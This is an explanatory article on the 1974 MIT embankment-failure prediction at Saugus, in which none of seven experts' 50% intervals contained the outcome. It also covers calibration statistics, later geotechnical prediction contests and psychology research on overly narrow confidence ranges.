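# The Hynes–Vanmarcke embankment prediction and expert overconfidence

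## The 1974 embankment test and what the engineers were asked

In 1974 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology piled extra soil onto a highway embankment north of Boston until the soft clay beneath it gave way. Seven invited experts predicted how much added soil would cause the failure, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke reported the exercise in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, a 1976 paper in the proceedings of a specialty conference of the American Society of Civil Engineers' Engineering Mechanics Division. Writers on psychology and risk later cited the result as an example of expert overconfidence.

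The conference volume is hard to find, and the fullest later account is by John Christian, a consulting geotechnical engineer (an engineer who works with soil and rock). In *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*, Christian (2007) describes the test to illustrate a general claim that experts tend to get the expected value about right but understate how uncertain they are.

### How an embankment on soft clay fails

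An embankment is a long bank of compacted earth that carries a road or railway over low ground. When it is built on soft clay, the main danger is that the ground beneath it will fail. If the clay is too weak to support the weight of the fill, a large mass of soil rotates, sinking under the bank and heaving up beyond the bank's edge.

Lawrence Gilbert, an Army engineer on study leave, set out the usual calculation in a master's thesis that he submitted to MIT in August 1974, with Vanmarcke as one of his two supervisors. Gilbert (1977), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Embankment Stability Problems*, treats the surface on which the soil slides as an arc of a circle and compares two moments, or turning effects, about the circle's center:

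$$FS = \frac{s \, L \, r}{W \, a}$$

The numerator is the moment resisting the slide, which is the clay's average shear strength along the arc, $s$, times the arc's length $L$ and radius $r$. The denominator is the moment driving it, which is the weight of the soil inside the arc, $W$, times the horizontal distance $a$ from the circle's center to that soil's center of gravity. Their ratio, $FS$, is the safety factor. An engineer tries many arcs and keeps the one with the lowest safety factor. The bank should stand while that factor stays above 1. Each new layer of fill adds to $W$, and when the factor falls to 1, the two moments balance and the slide begins.

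The relevant strength is the clay's undrained shear strength, its resistance to sliding when load increases faster than water can drain out. Clay drains so slowly that a few weeks of earthmoving count as fast loading. At first the water in the clay's pores carries much of the new weight, and the clay is no stronger than before. Over months and years the water seeps out, the grains pack closer together, and the clay gets stronger. This process, called consolidation, is why a bank on soft clay is usually in most danger during construction and just after it.

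When an engineer predicts how much more fill an existing bank can take before it fails, a small error in the estimated strength of the clay produces a much larger percentage error in the added height. For example, a hypothetical bank is 40 ft high and would fail at 60 ft. The load grows roughly in proportion to the height, so an engineer who overestimates the clay's strength by 10% will expect failure at about 66 ft. The 6 ft error is 10% of the total height at failure but 30% of the 20 ft still to be added.

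### Why the clay's strength is hard to know

A 10% error in strength would be a good result. Engineers measure undrained strength either in the ground, typically by pushing a bladed vane into the clay and twisting it until the clay shears, or in a laboratory, by compressing a sample. Taking clay out of the ground disturbs it, so Gilbert puts "undisturbed" in quotation marks when he writes about such samples. The vane disturbs the clay too. Gilbert cites a series of tests on a very sensitive clay in which vanes left in the ground for a day before turning gave much higher strengths than vanes turned immediately. Shells, bits of wood and lenses of sand can also raise the readings, and the vane stresses the clay differently from any embankment.

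Errors like these bias every reading in the same direction, so running more tests does not average them out. In the 1970s, engineers addressed this by studying embankments that had failed, working out what strength the clay must have had, and deriving a correction factor for the vane. *Embankment on Soft and Sensitive Clay Foundation* (1975) describes one such embankment, a test embankment that failed although its computed safety factor was above 1, because the vane had overestimated the clay's strength. But a correction factor derived from scattered data from old failures is itself uncertain. When Gilbert applied a probability model to two test sections, the correction was the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of random testing error and real variation in the soil.

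That real variation can still be large. T. William Lambe, who led soil mechanics at MIT, monitored another test embankment close to the Interstate 95 site. The most important finding in *Performance of the Foundation Under a High Embankment* (Lambe, 1972) was how differently three closely spaced platforms had settled.

Designers can tolerate all this because they only need the bank to stand, which does not require knowing its true strength. Gilbert quotes a customary safety factor of 1.3 to 1.5 for earthworks and an estimate that about 5 in 1,000 of them fail. He notes that some engineers add a further margin by using a deliberately low strength in their calculations. These practices help prevent failures, but they also mean that engineers seldom find out how much load a bank could have carried. When the task is to predict failure, an estimate of strength that is too low is an error, even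 if it would be prudent in a design.

### The site

The embankment stood on a tidal meadow in Saugus, Massachusetts, on the planned route of Interstate 95. MIT began studying it for the state's Department of Public Works in June 1965 to test methods of predicting how embankments behave. *Soil Instrumentation for the I-95 MIT-MDPW Test Embankment* (Wolfskill and Soydemir, 1971) describes the plan to install instruments in the embankment, predict its behavior, and compare the predictions with the measurements.

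The section at distance mark Station 246 had about 6 ft of peat at the surface, then 10 ft of sand, then 130 ft of soft gray clay known locally as Boston Blue Clay. The builders dug out the peat and replaced it with granular fill. The clay's undrained strength was about 1 ton per square foot near the top, where a past fall in sea level had left it firmer, and about 0.65 near the middle. Thin seams of sand and silt ran through the clay. The engineers expected several feet of settlement and thought foundation stability would be a serious problem.

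The bank was also much heavier than the road required. The plan called for a permanent embankment up to an elevation of about 18 ft, with a temporary overload on top that brought it to about 40 ft. The overload would compress the clay in advance, and the builders were to remove it before they laid the pavement. At Station 246 the fill reached 36 ft in November 1968 and 40 ft the following May. The state never finished this stretch of the highway, so MIT had the rare use of a full-sized, well-studied embankment that was no longer needed.

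MIT chose a different station for the failure test. *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay* (Hawkes, Marr and Lambe, 1976) reports that the embankment there was 40 ft high and had rested on 120 ft of the clay since 1968. After about six years under load, the clay had gained only part of the strength it would eventually gain. Predictors had to judge how much it had gained, a difficulty that a new embankment would not have posed. Pressure gauges in the clay can help, because falling water pressure shows how far consolidation has gone. But such gauges wear out, and Wolfskill and Soydemir report that about half of those at Station 246 had failed within two years.

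### The loading and the symposium

MIT and the Department of Public Works planned to load the chosen station to complete failure during the summer of 1974. MIT's own team forecast how far the ground would settle and shift under the new fill, and made most of these forecasts before the loading began. Two of the methods predicted too little settlement and a third too much. Hawkes and colleagues describe all three as within 100% of the measured values, which could mean an error nearly as large as the settlement itself. These forecasts of movement were separate from the seven experts' predictions of failure.

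The experts made their predictions as part of what Christian calls an international workshop. This was almost certainly the Foundation Deformation Prediction Symposium, which MIT held on 13–15 November 1974 in cooperation with the state department and the Federal Highway Administration. MIT's *Proceedings of the Foundation Deformation Prediction Symposium* (1975) fill two volumes.

Christian describes the seven as "acknowledged experts" but does not name them. He says the audience, whose members also made estimates, had much less time for the work, which suggests that the seven had prepared their answers with some care. He does not list the soil data they received, but poor data would excuse only a poor best estimate, not a narrow range, because an engineer who knows little about the clay can always state a wide one.

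The order of events is also unclear. If the loading kept to its schedule, the embankment had failed weeks before the symposium opened. The experts may have sent in their predictions before the failure, or made them afterwards without knowing the result. Christian's account fits either. Lambe's 1973 Rankine Lecture, "Predictions in soil engineering", had already classed predictions by whether the engineer makes them before, during or after the event, and then by whether the engineer already knows the outcome. For a test of judgment, only knowledge of the outcome really matters, and the experts probably did not have it. All seven stated ranges that left out the amount of fill that brought the bank down, which an expert who knew that amount would hardly have done.

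### The question

The quantity to predict was the additional fill to failure: the height of soil, in feet, that MIT would have to add to the existing embankment before the clay foundation gave way. By Christian's account, each expert supplied

- a best estimate, the single most representative value;
- a 50% interval, a range that the expert thought had an even chance of containing the true value;
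- a minimum and a maximum.

Christian is paraphrasing, so the original question may have used somewhat different words. He also calls the 50% interval the interquartile range, which is slightly more specific. If an engineer gives an interquartile range of 10 to 16 ft, this means a 25% chance that the bank fails before it has taken 10 ft of new fill, a 50% chance that it fails between 10 and 16 ft, and a 25% chance that it is still standing at 16 ft. The engineer expects the range to miss half the time, so a single miss doesn't show poor judgment.

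The minimum and maximum are less precise than the 50% interval because they had no stated probability that someone could check. One engineer might take "maximum" to mean a height that the bank could not conceivably survive, and another a height that it probably would not.

The number measures the engineer's state of knowledge. Christian compares the ground to a shuffled deck of cards, whose order is fixed although the players do not know it. The clay at Saugus would fail under a definite load, which was not random like a throw of dice. An engineer who gives an interval of 6 ft is claiming to be able to locate a fixed but unknown quantity that closely.

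### How to score such answers

A sound 50% interval misses half the time, so it takes many intervals, not one, to show whether a person's confidence is justified. Suppose that someone answers ten unrelated questions with a 50% interval each. If the stated confidence is right, about five of the ten intervals should contain the true values. The hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and the surprise rate is the share that don't, so five hits out of ten make both rates 50%. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often a person proves right, so a well-calibrated person's 50% intervals have a hit rate of about 50% over many questions.

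Luck makes calibration hard to judge from only a few questions. A perfectly calibrated person gets exactly five hits out of ten only about a quarter of the time, and between four and six about two thirds of the time. The same person would get two hits or fewer about one time in eighteen, and none about one time in a thousand. These odds assume that the questions are independent, meaning that missing one doesn't make missing the next more likely.

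Overconfidence here means giving intervals that are too narrow, so that they contain the true value less often than the stated confidence implies. Psychologists also call this overprecision, which is a clearer term because the error has nothing to do with boasting or a high opinion of one's own skill. A modest engineer who gives a range of 12 to 14 ft when the evidence supports only 5 to 25 ft is overconfident in this sense. Intervals can also be too wide, as when someone's 50% intervals contain the true value nine times out of ten.

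Good calibration alone does not make someone a good forecaster. A person could reach a hit rate of 50% by giving absurdly wide ranges for half the questions and absurdly narrow ones for the rest, but those ranges would be useless. An accurate best estimate does not guarantee good calibration either. An engineer whose estimate is off by 3 ft will still miss if the range extends only 2 ft either way.

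## What the seven experts and the audience predicted

The embankment failed when MIT had added 18.7 ft of fill. The seven experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 ft, and none of their 50% intervals contained 18.7 ft. Christian, who takes the figures from Hynes and Vanmarcke's paper, also gives results for the minimum and maximum values and for the audience. Of the 26 audience members who handed in estimates, 16 gave 50% intervals that contained the right answer.

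| Ranges | Contained 18.7 ft | Hit rate | Hit rate if well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' 50% intervals | 0 of 7 | 0% | about 50% |
| Experts' minimum to maximum | 3 of 7 | 43% | no stated probability |
| Audience's 50% intervals | 16 of 26 | 62% | about 50% |

### The best estimates

The experts' average best estimate was 3.1 ft too low. That is 17% of the fill that MIT added, but Christian still calls it a good estimate because the whole height of the bank matters, not just the added fill. Hawkes and colleagues give the height before loading as 40 ft, so the bank failed at about 58.7 ft, while the experts on average expected 55.6 ft. That is an error of only 5% in the total height, which implies an error of about 5% in the strength of the clay.

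The 5% figure slightly overstates the accuracy, though, because everyone knew the bank was already standing at 40 ft. Someone who predicted that it would collapse as soon as fill was added would have been 100% wrong about the added fill but only 32% wrong about the total height.

Averaging also hides what the individual experts did, because high and low estimates cancel. If $x_i$ are the $n$ estimates, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $t$ is the true value, then

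$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i-t)^2 \; - \; \frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the average prediction. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individual predictions, and the second measures how much those predictions differ. The more they differ, the further the error on the left falls below the individuals' average squared error. This follows from arithmetic, so it would hold even if the seven people knew nothing about soil.

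The experts apparently disagreed. Christian writes that the audience's best estimates were "once again" spread about evenly around the actual result, which implies that the experts' estimates also lay on both sides of 18.7 ft. The experts' average was 15.6 ft, so if one of them estimated more than 18.7 ft, the other six averaged less than 15.1 ft. If two did, the other five averaged less than 14.4 ft, which is at least 4.3 ft too low. The test therefore supports Christian's view that experts as a group get the expected value about right, but it is weaker evidence that any one expert does.

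### The ranges

An expert with a poor best estimate is overconfident only if the range around it is too narrow to allow for the error. At Saugus, the range did not have to be very wide to contain the answer. An expert whose best estimate was exactly the average, 15.6 ft, needed a range of 12.5 to 18.7 ft. Giving a narrower range would have meant believing there was a 50% chance that the clay's strength was known to within less than 6%. If the expert had instead believed there was a 50% chance that it was known to within 10%, which is still optimistic, the range would have extended about 5.6 ft (10% of 55.6 ft) either side of the best estimate. It would have run from about 10 to 21 ft and comfortably contained the answer.

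Only three of the seven experts gave a minimum and maximum that contained the observed value of 18.7 ft. According to Christian, many of the seven ranges were also about as wide as the same expert's 50% interval, or even narrower. Taken literally, a minimum and maximum span every possible value, so that range should be wider than the 50% interval. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that engineers differ widely in how they interpret "minimum" and "maximum," and called the words "essentially meaningless unless related to relative likelihood or probability."

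This confusion casts some doubt on the 50% intervals too. An engineer who gives a maximum lower than the top of their 50% interval may not have clearly understood what a 50% interval is. Christian warns that experts trained in one field may not understand the statistical implications of what they say, and that getting usable probabilities from them takes some feedback and several rounds of questions. If the experts at MIT answered once, without practice, the test partly measured their unfamiliarity with the question. That would still matter to anyone relying on their ranges, but better questioning might fix it.

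The experts' intervals were much more likely to be 50% ranges than 95% ranges, although the sources conflict. Christian defines the range in words, gives its technical name, and compares the number of hits with an expected half. Gregory Baecher, a civil engineer at the University of Maryland, labels the intervals "95% bounds" in lecture slides printed in Baecher and Bonaparte's *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture* (2019), but he credits another author's replotting of the figure. If that label were right, the result would be far worse for the experts, because seven independent, well-calibrated 95% intervals would all miss less than once in a billion tries.

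### Could all seven have been unlucky?

If each expert's interval had an even chance of containing the answer, independently of the others, all seven would miss with probability $(1/2)^7$, or 1 in 128. Christian makes the same comparison more informally, noting that three or four of the intervals should have contained 18.7 ft.

However, the chances were not independent. The experts were all making predictions about the same embankment, presumably from much the same soil data, with similar methods of calculation and similar corrections to the vane readings. If the clay was unusual in some way that the data did not reveal, all their predictions could have been wrong for the same reason. Baecher's *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023) describes the same problem in the analysis of large engineering systems, where bias in the soil measurements makes the errors of different predictions correlated.

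In the extreme case, all seven experts have the same information and give the same interval, so they all hit or all miss, and seven misses are no more surprising than one. The chance that seven well-calibrated experts all miss is therefore between 1 in 128 and 1 in 2, depending on how much of their error they share.

In a simple model of partly shared errors, each expert's error is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, both normally distributed, and each expert gives a correctly sized 50% interval centered on their best estimate. If the shared part accounts for half of the variance, all seven intervals miss about 1 time in 20. If it accounts for four fifths, they all miss about 1 time in 6. The figure of 1 in 128, which assumes independent errors, is therefore misleading, and the number of misses alone isn't enough to conclude that the seven engineers were overconfident.

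The direction of the misses also matters. Unexpectedly strong clay would make everyone's estimate too low. But if the best estimates lay on both sides of 18.7 ft, as Christian's wording implies, then some experts missed low and others missed high, which a shared error explains badly. In the same model, the chance that all seven miss with at least one on each side is about 1 in 130 with no shared error and about 1 in 390 with half of the variance shared. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but shared error generally makes seven misses in one direction more likely and seven misses split between both directions less likely, because it tends to keep the estimates on the same side of the truth.

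Another argument for overconfidence does not depend on where the bank actually failed. An expert who missed high had an interval entirely above 18.7 ft, and one who missed low had an interval entirely below it, so the two intervals did not overlap. If these two engineers disagreed in the same way at 100 sites, each would need about 50 hits to be calibrated, or 100 between them. Only one of them can be right at any site, so one or the other would have to be right at every site. It is not believable that no bank would ever fail in the gap between their intervals or beyond either of them, so at least one of the two must be overconfident. The argument doesn't show which one, or that all seven were.

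Hartford and Baecher (2023), in *Poorly-informative priors in geotechnical risk analysis*, accept that a probability is only a statement of belief and that two experts can therefore hold different ones without either being mistaken. But they point out that a client who hires an expert wants to know whether the expert's beliefs agree with how often things happen. By that standard, the two engineers can't both be reliable.

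### The audience as a comparison group

The audience did well on the same embankment, with 16 of their 26 intervals containing the result. If all 26 people were well calibrated, about 13 of their 50% intervals should contain it, and with independent errors, 16 or more would do so about one time in six. Whatever was unusual about the clay at Saugus did not prevent people from giving a range that contained the result.

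Could the difference between the two groups be chance? Of the 33 people who gave intervals, 17 missed: the seven experts and ten members of the audience. If experts and audience were equally likely to miss, the seven experts would be a random draw from the 33, and the probability that all of them came from the 17 who missed is

$$\frac{\binom{17}{7}}{\binom{33}{7}} = \frac{19{,}448}{4{,}272{,}048} \approx 0.0046$$

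or about 1 in 220. A reader who would have been equally struck by seven expert hits should add the chance of that result as well, which brings the total to about 0.007.

This comparison avoids the problem of the single outcome because it takes the outcome as given and depends only on who missed. It still assumes that, apart from the outcome, people's errors were unrelated. If the experts shared something the audience lacked, such as a favorite method or extensive test results, they count as fewer than seven separate opinions. If they counted as only three, the probability that all three would be among those who missed would rise to about 0.08, and the evidence would be suggestive but no longer strong.

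The calculation also assumes that the 26 were typical of the audience and worked without help. People who had no idea of the answer may have handed in nothing. If the audience had already heard the experts present seven conflicting predictions, they had information that no single expert had, and the disagreement gave them a good reason to choose a wide range. Christian says only that the audience had much less time and that the reason for its better result is unclear. Psychologists have offered explanations, but the 1974 figures are not enough to determine which is right.

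The audience's higher hit rate shows that its stated confidence matched its knowledge better than the experts' did on this occasion. It doesn't show that the audience knew more about the clay. An audience member who answered "5 to 30 ft" would have been right but would have given a contractor little useful information. Christian plots the experts' intervals but gives no widths for the audience's.

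### Other prediction contests in soil engineering

Geotechnical engineers have held several similar contests since 1974. Norbert Morgenstern of the University of Alberta graded predictions from some of them in a Hong Kong lecture, *Performance in Geotechnical Practice* (2000). He calls a prediction excellent if it falls within 5% of the measured value, good within 15%, fair within 25%, poor within 50%, and bad beyond that.

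The grade depends heavily on whether one measures added fill or total height. The 1974 experts' average of 15.6 ft is 83% of the actual added fill, which earns a "fair". As a total height, their average is 55.6 ft, or 94.7% of the actual figure, which earns a "good" and is just short of "excellent". Even the person who expected the bank to collapse under the first truckload would get a "poor" on total height, which is not the bottom grade.

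Morgenstern lists ten predictors for the MIT contest, while Christian gives seven. Neither explains the difference. Three people may have given a best estimate without a usable range, or predicted the ground's movement but not its failure. If so, both counts could be right, and the three extra predictors would not affect the seven intervals.

The closest parallel to Saugus is the Muar embankment in Malaysia. In 1989, after a detailed soil investigation, the Malaysian Highway Authority built a full-scale trial bank on soft marine clay in the Muar River valley and invited about thirty consultants to predict how it would behave, including the height at which it would fail. It failed when the fill was 5.4 m (nearly 18 ft) thick. About the same height was added at Saugus, but on top of an existing bank, so the two contests should be compared by total height. A 3 ft error at Muar would imply an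 error of about 17% in the strength of the clay, three times what the same error would imply at Saugus.

Morgenstern's other cases concern foundations. In one contest, about thirty predictors estimated the maximum load that spread footings on sand could bear and how far the footings would settle under their design load. (A spread footing is a broad, shallow base that distributes a column's weight over the soil.) In another, sixteen predictors estimated the resistance of a driven pile, with separate figures for shaft friction and base support. Sand drains quickly and doesn't trap water pressure as clay can, so these predictions required different skills from those at Saugus.

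Morgenstern graded only best estimates. An engineer who says "5 m, give or take half a meter" gets the same grade as one who says "5 m, but it could easily be 3 or 8", so the grades could not show whether predictors knew how far to trust their own numbers. The 1974 contest is unusual because Hynes and Vanmarcke had intervals from two groups to check.

The contests can still help an engineer set a sensible range. If half of the entrants in earlier contests missed by more than 25%, a new entrant with no special advantage should give a 50% interval that extends about 25% either way. Federal Highway Administration report RD-97-068 provides some of the data needed to do this for footings. It describes tests of five large square footings on sand, compiles a database of load tests and case histories, and evaluates the accuracy of the usual prediction methods.

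Engineers have more often studied why a prediction missed. *Lessons Learned from Missed Predictions* (1994) examines structures that performed differently than engineers had expected, looks for the probable causes, and urges engineers to question every step of a prediction. That should improve best estimates, but it will improve intervals only if engineers also record how often and by how much they missed, and widen their intervals accordingly.

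More contests with a single outcome would have the same problem of shared error, so it is better to ask each expert many questions. Hathout, Vuillet and colleagues did this for river levees, the banks that hold back floods, in *Expert judgments calibration and combination for assessment of river levee failure probability* (2019). They used Cooke's method, in which experts first give ranges for quantities that the analyst can check, and the analyst then gives more weight to the experts whose ranges did well. Their test questions focused on sliding, which is how the bank at Saugus failed. In 2023, Hartford and Baecher, writing mainly about dams, were still proposing a procedure for checking experts' judgments against how structures later performed, and they called the need for one increasingly pressing.

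## Experiments and professional records on how wide people set their ranges

People who answer many questions usually set their ranges too narrow, though seldom by as much as the seven engineers at MIT. In the best-known experiment, about a third of students' 50% intervals contained the true value. Professionals vary much more. Some weather forecasters are almost perfectly calibrated, while chief financial officers do worse than the students.

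### Students and unfamiliar quantities

Alpert and Raiffa reported the experiment in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a Harvard draft from 1969 that was published in 1982. Their subjects were students, mostly at Harvard Business School, who already knew the basics of decision analysis. For each unknown quantity, a student wrote down five numbers: a middle value, the two ends of a 50% interval, and two extremes. One group chose extremes meant to leave a 1% chance on each side, which makes a 98% interval. The true value should have fallen outside that interval 2% of the time, but it fell outside 46% of the time.

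Alpert and Raiffa described the extremes differently to other groups of students. The true value fell outside the range 40% of the time when it should have done so twice in a thousand, 47% when the extremes were called "minimum" and "maximum", and 38% when they were called "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high". The students seem to have given much the same range whatever the label. Many of the engineers at MIT similarly gave a minimum and maximum no wider than their 50% intervals.

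The students' 50% intervals are the fair comparison for the engineers' embankment predictions. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, quotes Alpert and Raiffa's finding that twice as many true values fell outside these intervals as inside. If the engineers were as overconfident as the students, with a hit rate of 34%, seven independent intervals would all miss about one time in 18, compared with one in 128 if the engineers were well calibrated. So the embankment result would be unlikely even for people with the usual degree of overconfidence, unless their errors had much in common.

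Training helped when Alpert and Raiffa tested it on three more groups. They scored each group's ranges for ten quantities, explained the results at length, urged people to spread out their extremes, and then gave them ten new quantities. The share of true values outside the 98% intervals fell from 34% to 19%, and the share inside the 50% intervals rose from about 34% to 44%.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to engineering, because most of the questions tested general knowledge that the students had no reason to have. An experimenter who picks surprising facts from an almanac will make people look more overconfident than one who asks about familiar things. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's questions concerned the students themselves, such as what share of them preferred bourbon to Scotch, and on those two the 50% intervals contained the true value 58% of the time. When Selvidge (1975) used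 only questions of that kind, the hit rates were 50% and 56%.

Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed this research in a chapter published in 1982. The summary of their 1981 version, reprinted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), describes narrow ranges as "a nearly universal bias", with some weather forecasters as an exception, and states that 20% to 50% of true values typically lie outside 98% intervals. Neither the summary nor the table of interval studies that the three had compiled in the 1970s mentions the embankment, so their conclusion seems to be independent of the MIT result. In the studies in that table, 50% intervals set before any training contained the true value between 16% and 57% of the time, with most rates below 50%.

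### Professionals with many outcomes

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked weather forecasters for ranges on the next day's high temperature. In two experiments, five forecasters who set their own range widths made 132 and 432 forecasts. The actual high fell within their 50% intervals 45% of the time in the first experiment and 54% in the second. For their 75% intervals, the figures were 73% and 79%.

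These forecasters learned the answer the next day and then predicted the same quantity again. Forecasters at the United States Weather Bureau had also been routinely stating probabilities of rain. In more than 16,800 of the bureau's short-range rain forecasts from 1967 and 1968, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points. Murphy attributed this close match to the forecasters' years of experience with probabilities.

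Knowing about the weather is apparently not enough to make people's ranges well calibrated. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein (1971) collected 1,269 forecasts from 28 people, including some for temperatures four or five days ahead and for total rainfall over five days. The 50% intervals implied by the group's answers contained the true value only about 27% of the time. His subjects assigned probabilities to fixed categories instead of choosing a range, which may partly explain why his result differs from Murphy and Winkler's.

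Doctors are a much-cited example of bad calibration. In *Physicians' use of probabilistic information in a real clinical setting* (1981), Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead had physicians estimate the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough. When the physicians put the chance at nearly 90%, fewer than 20% of the patients had it. The researchers used chest X-rays to determine who had pneumonia, but doctors get poorer feedback in ordinary practice, since a patient who recovers on antibiotics may or may not have had it.

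The physicians' estimates are weak evidence about ranges, because each was the probability of a single yes-or-no event. The physicians also had a reason to err upwards, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm. Weather forecasters in Salt Lake City in 1951 also overstated the chance of rain, perhaps because people mind getting soaked more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. Neither error implies that the same people would set a range too narrow.

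For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American financial executives every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives predicted the coming year's return on the S&P 500 share index. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The actual return fell within these 80% intervals in 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts.

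As with the seven engineers, the number of forecasts overstates the evidence, because everyone surveyed in a given quarter was predicting the same market return. The 40 quarterly surveys also covered overlapping years, so there were only about ten separate outcomes. The decade included two crashes, but even in the calmest quarters the hit rate was only 59%.

The widths of the intervals are better evidence than the outcomes. The executives' average interval spanned 14.5 percentage points, whereas the middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns follow a normal curve with that historical spread, a 14.5-point interval centered on the mean would contain the actual return about 34% of the time, close to the observed 36.3%. The executives could have looked up past returns, but only 3.4% of them gave an interval as wide as those returns implied. Between 5% and 8% of those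 invited responded to a typical survey, so the figures may not describe finance chiefs in general.

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed executives who took part repeatedly, using 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The executives widened their ranges considerably after a miss, but the ranges were still far too narrow. Their best estimates were unbiased, which fits Christian's general claim about experts.

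Feedback on outcomes does not always correct ranges that are too narrow, even when it comes quickly. In unpublished work, Pratt had one expert predict the attendance at 175 films or double features in two local theaters over more than a year. The expert learned how each prediction turned out, yet only 37% of the 50% intervals contained the actual attendance, and calibration improved only in the first few days.

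| Who set the ranges | Forecasts | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard students, before training | about 2,270 | 50% | 34% | none yet |
| The same students, after training | about 2,270 | 50% | 44% | scores and an explanation |
| Weather forecasters, next day's high | 564 | 50% | 52% | the next day |
| Film attendance expert | 175 | 50% | 37% | after each showing |
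| Finance chiefs, one-year stock return | 13,346 | 80% | 36% | after a year, with no score |

Auditors are an exception. Tomassini and colleagues (1982) asked them to estimate balances in financial statements, and their 50% and 80% intervals were too wide. Their 98% intervals contained the true balance 93% of the time. The researchers trained the auditors in detail and then let them revise their answers, much as Christian recommends for engineers, so the good result may be due more to the interviewing than to their profession.

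In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that calibration training transferred modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. An engineer who practices on almanac questions may therefore get no better at judging how clay will behave. About a third of their subjects needed no training on some tasks.

If people's ranges are too narrow by a consistent factor, multiplying them by that factor would correct them. For a 50% interval, Gelman suggests writing down a natural range without worrying about its exact probability, then making it about 1.5 times as wide. The factor comes from the normal curve, where a range that contains the truth a third of the time must be made 1.56 times as wide to contain it half the time. It would not suit everyone, because the finance chiefs' 80% intervals needed to be nearly three times as wide and the auditors' needed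 to be narrower. The psychologist Jon Baron, replying to Gelman, doubted that any mathematical fix would work consistently.

### Why ranges come out narrow

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people start from a best estimate and move too little away from it in each direction, which they called anchoring and adjustment. If so, asking for the best estimate first should strengthen the anchor and make ranges narrower. Several experimenters, including Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004), found instead that people who gave a best estimate gave wider ranges. Others have found some support for anchoring, so it may play a part, but it can't easily explain the embankment result, because members of the audience gave best estimates too.

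Peter Juslin and colleagues put the error in the evidence that people recall, and not in how they reason from it. On their account, a person asked about an unknown quantity thinks of a few similar cases and treats their spread as the spread of all such cases. A small sample usually misses the extremes. If $n$ cases come to mind at random from the same population as the unknown, the chance that the unknown lies between the smallest and the largest of them is

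$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With four cases, this is 60%. A person who took those four cases to cover nearly all the possibilities would have a surprise rate of 40%, close to what Alpert and Raiffa observed. Having only four cases in mind would also explain why their labels made so little difference, since the person would have no more extreme value to give when the question changed from "98%" to "astonishingly high".

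If the account is right, people should also do better when the questioner names a value and they supply the probability, because a small sample gives a biased estimate of a population's spread but an unbiased estimate of the share of cases below a given value. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1975) tried both methods. The surprise rate was 34% among students who set ranges and 5% among students who gave probabilities for stated values. Each group had only seven to nine students, but the difference is large.

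A shortage of remembered cases does not explain the results of Brown (1973), who gave 31 people the historical records they needed, such as several years of the consumer price index. The true values still fell outside their 98% intervals 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest figures in the records as their range. A shortage of cases also does not explain the narrow ranges set by finance chiefs, who could consult decades of market returns.

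Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster offered a different explanation, that people set narrow ranges partly because such ranges are useful. Suppose a house sells for \$525,000. Many people would prefer the estimate "\$480,000 to \$520,000" to "\$200,000 to \$800,000", even though only the second contains the price, because the second is too wide to help a buyer. A listener can also see immediately that a range is too wide to be useful, but needs many outcomes to judge whether someone is well calibrated. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, uses this trade-off to argue that narrow intervals need not reflect irrational beliefs.

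If people narrow their ranges to be informative, they should privately know that the ranges are too narrow for the stated confidence. The evidence mostly suggests that they believe their ranges. Hession and McCarthy (1974) urged 37 graduate students to check that each 50% interval contained half of the probability, and most of those who then changed their ranges made them narrower. Their hit rate was 25%. Pitz (1974) had six people divide each unknown quantity's possible values into three parts they considered equally likely and, a few days later, choose among bets on those parts. They strongly preferred to bet on the middle part, which they should have avoided if they knew they had made it too small. An engineer speaking as an invited expert may feel more pressure to be informative than a student filling in a form, but none of these experiments tested that.

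Soll and Klayman found that overconfidence also varied greatly with how they asked for the range, and that people did better when they considered the low and high ends separately. Some misses come from inconsistent widths. Even if someone's ranges have the right width on average, the ones that are too narrow lose more hits than the ones that are too wide gain. But the main cause in their data was that the ranges were too narrow overall, some only 40% as wide as they should have been. Even when Ben-David and colleagues asked about each end separately, in terms of a 1-in-10 chance, the hit rate was only 36.3%.

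### Why an audience might outscore experts

None of these accounts obviously predicts that 16 of 26 people in the audience would succeed where all seven experts failed. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv made the most direct comparison of experts and novices in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008). They gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design prevents differences in age or education from being mistaken for effects of expertise.

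Experts and novices both gave 90% intervals. On questions whose answers were percentages, the experts' intervals contained the true answer 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experts' intervals were centered closer to the truth, which should have raised this hit rate, but they were also narrower, and the two effects almost canceled out. On questions about quantities, such as the number of people a company employed, the experts' intervals were again centered closer to the truth but were not narrower, and their hit rate was somewhat higher, at 43% compared with 36% for novices.

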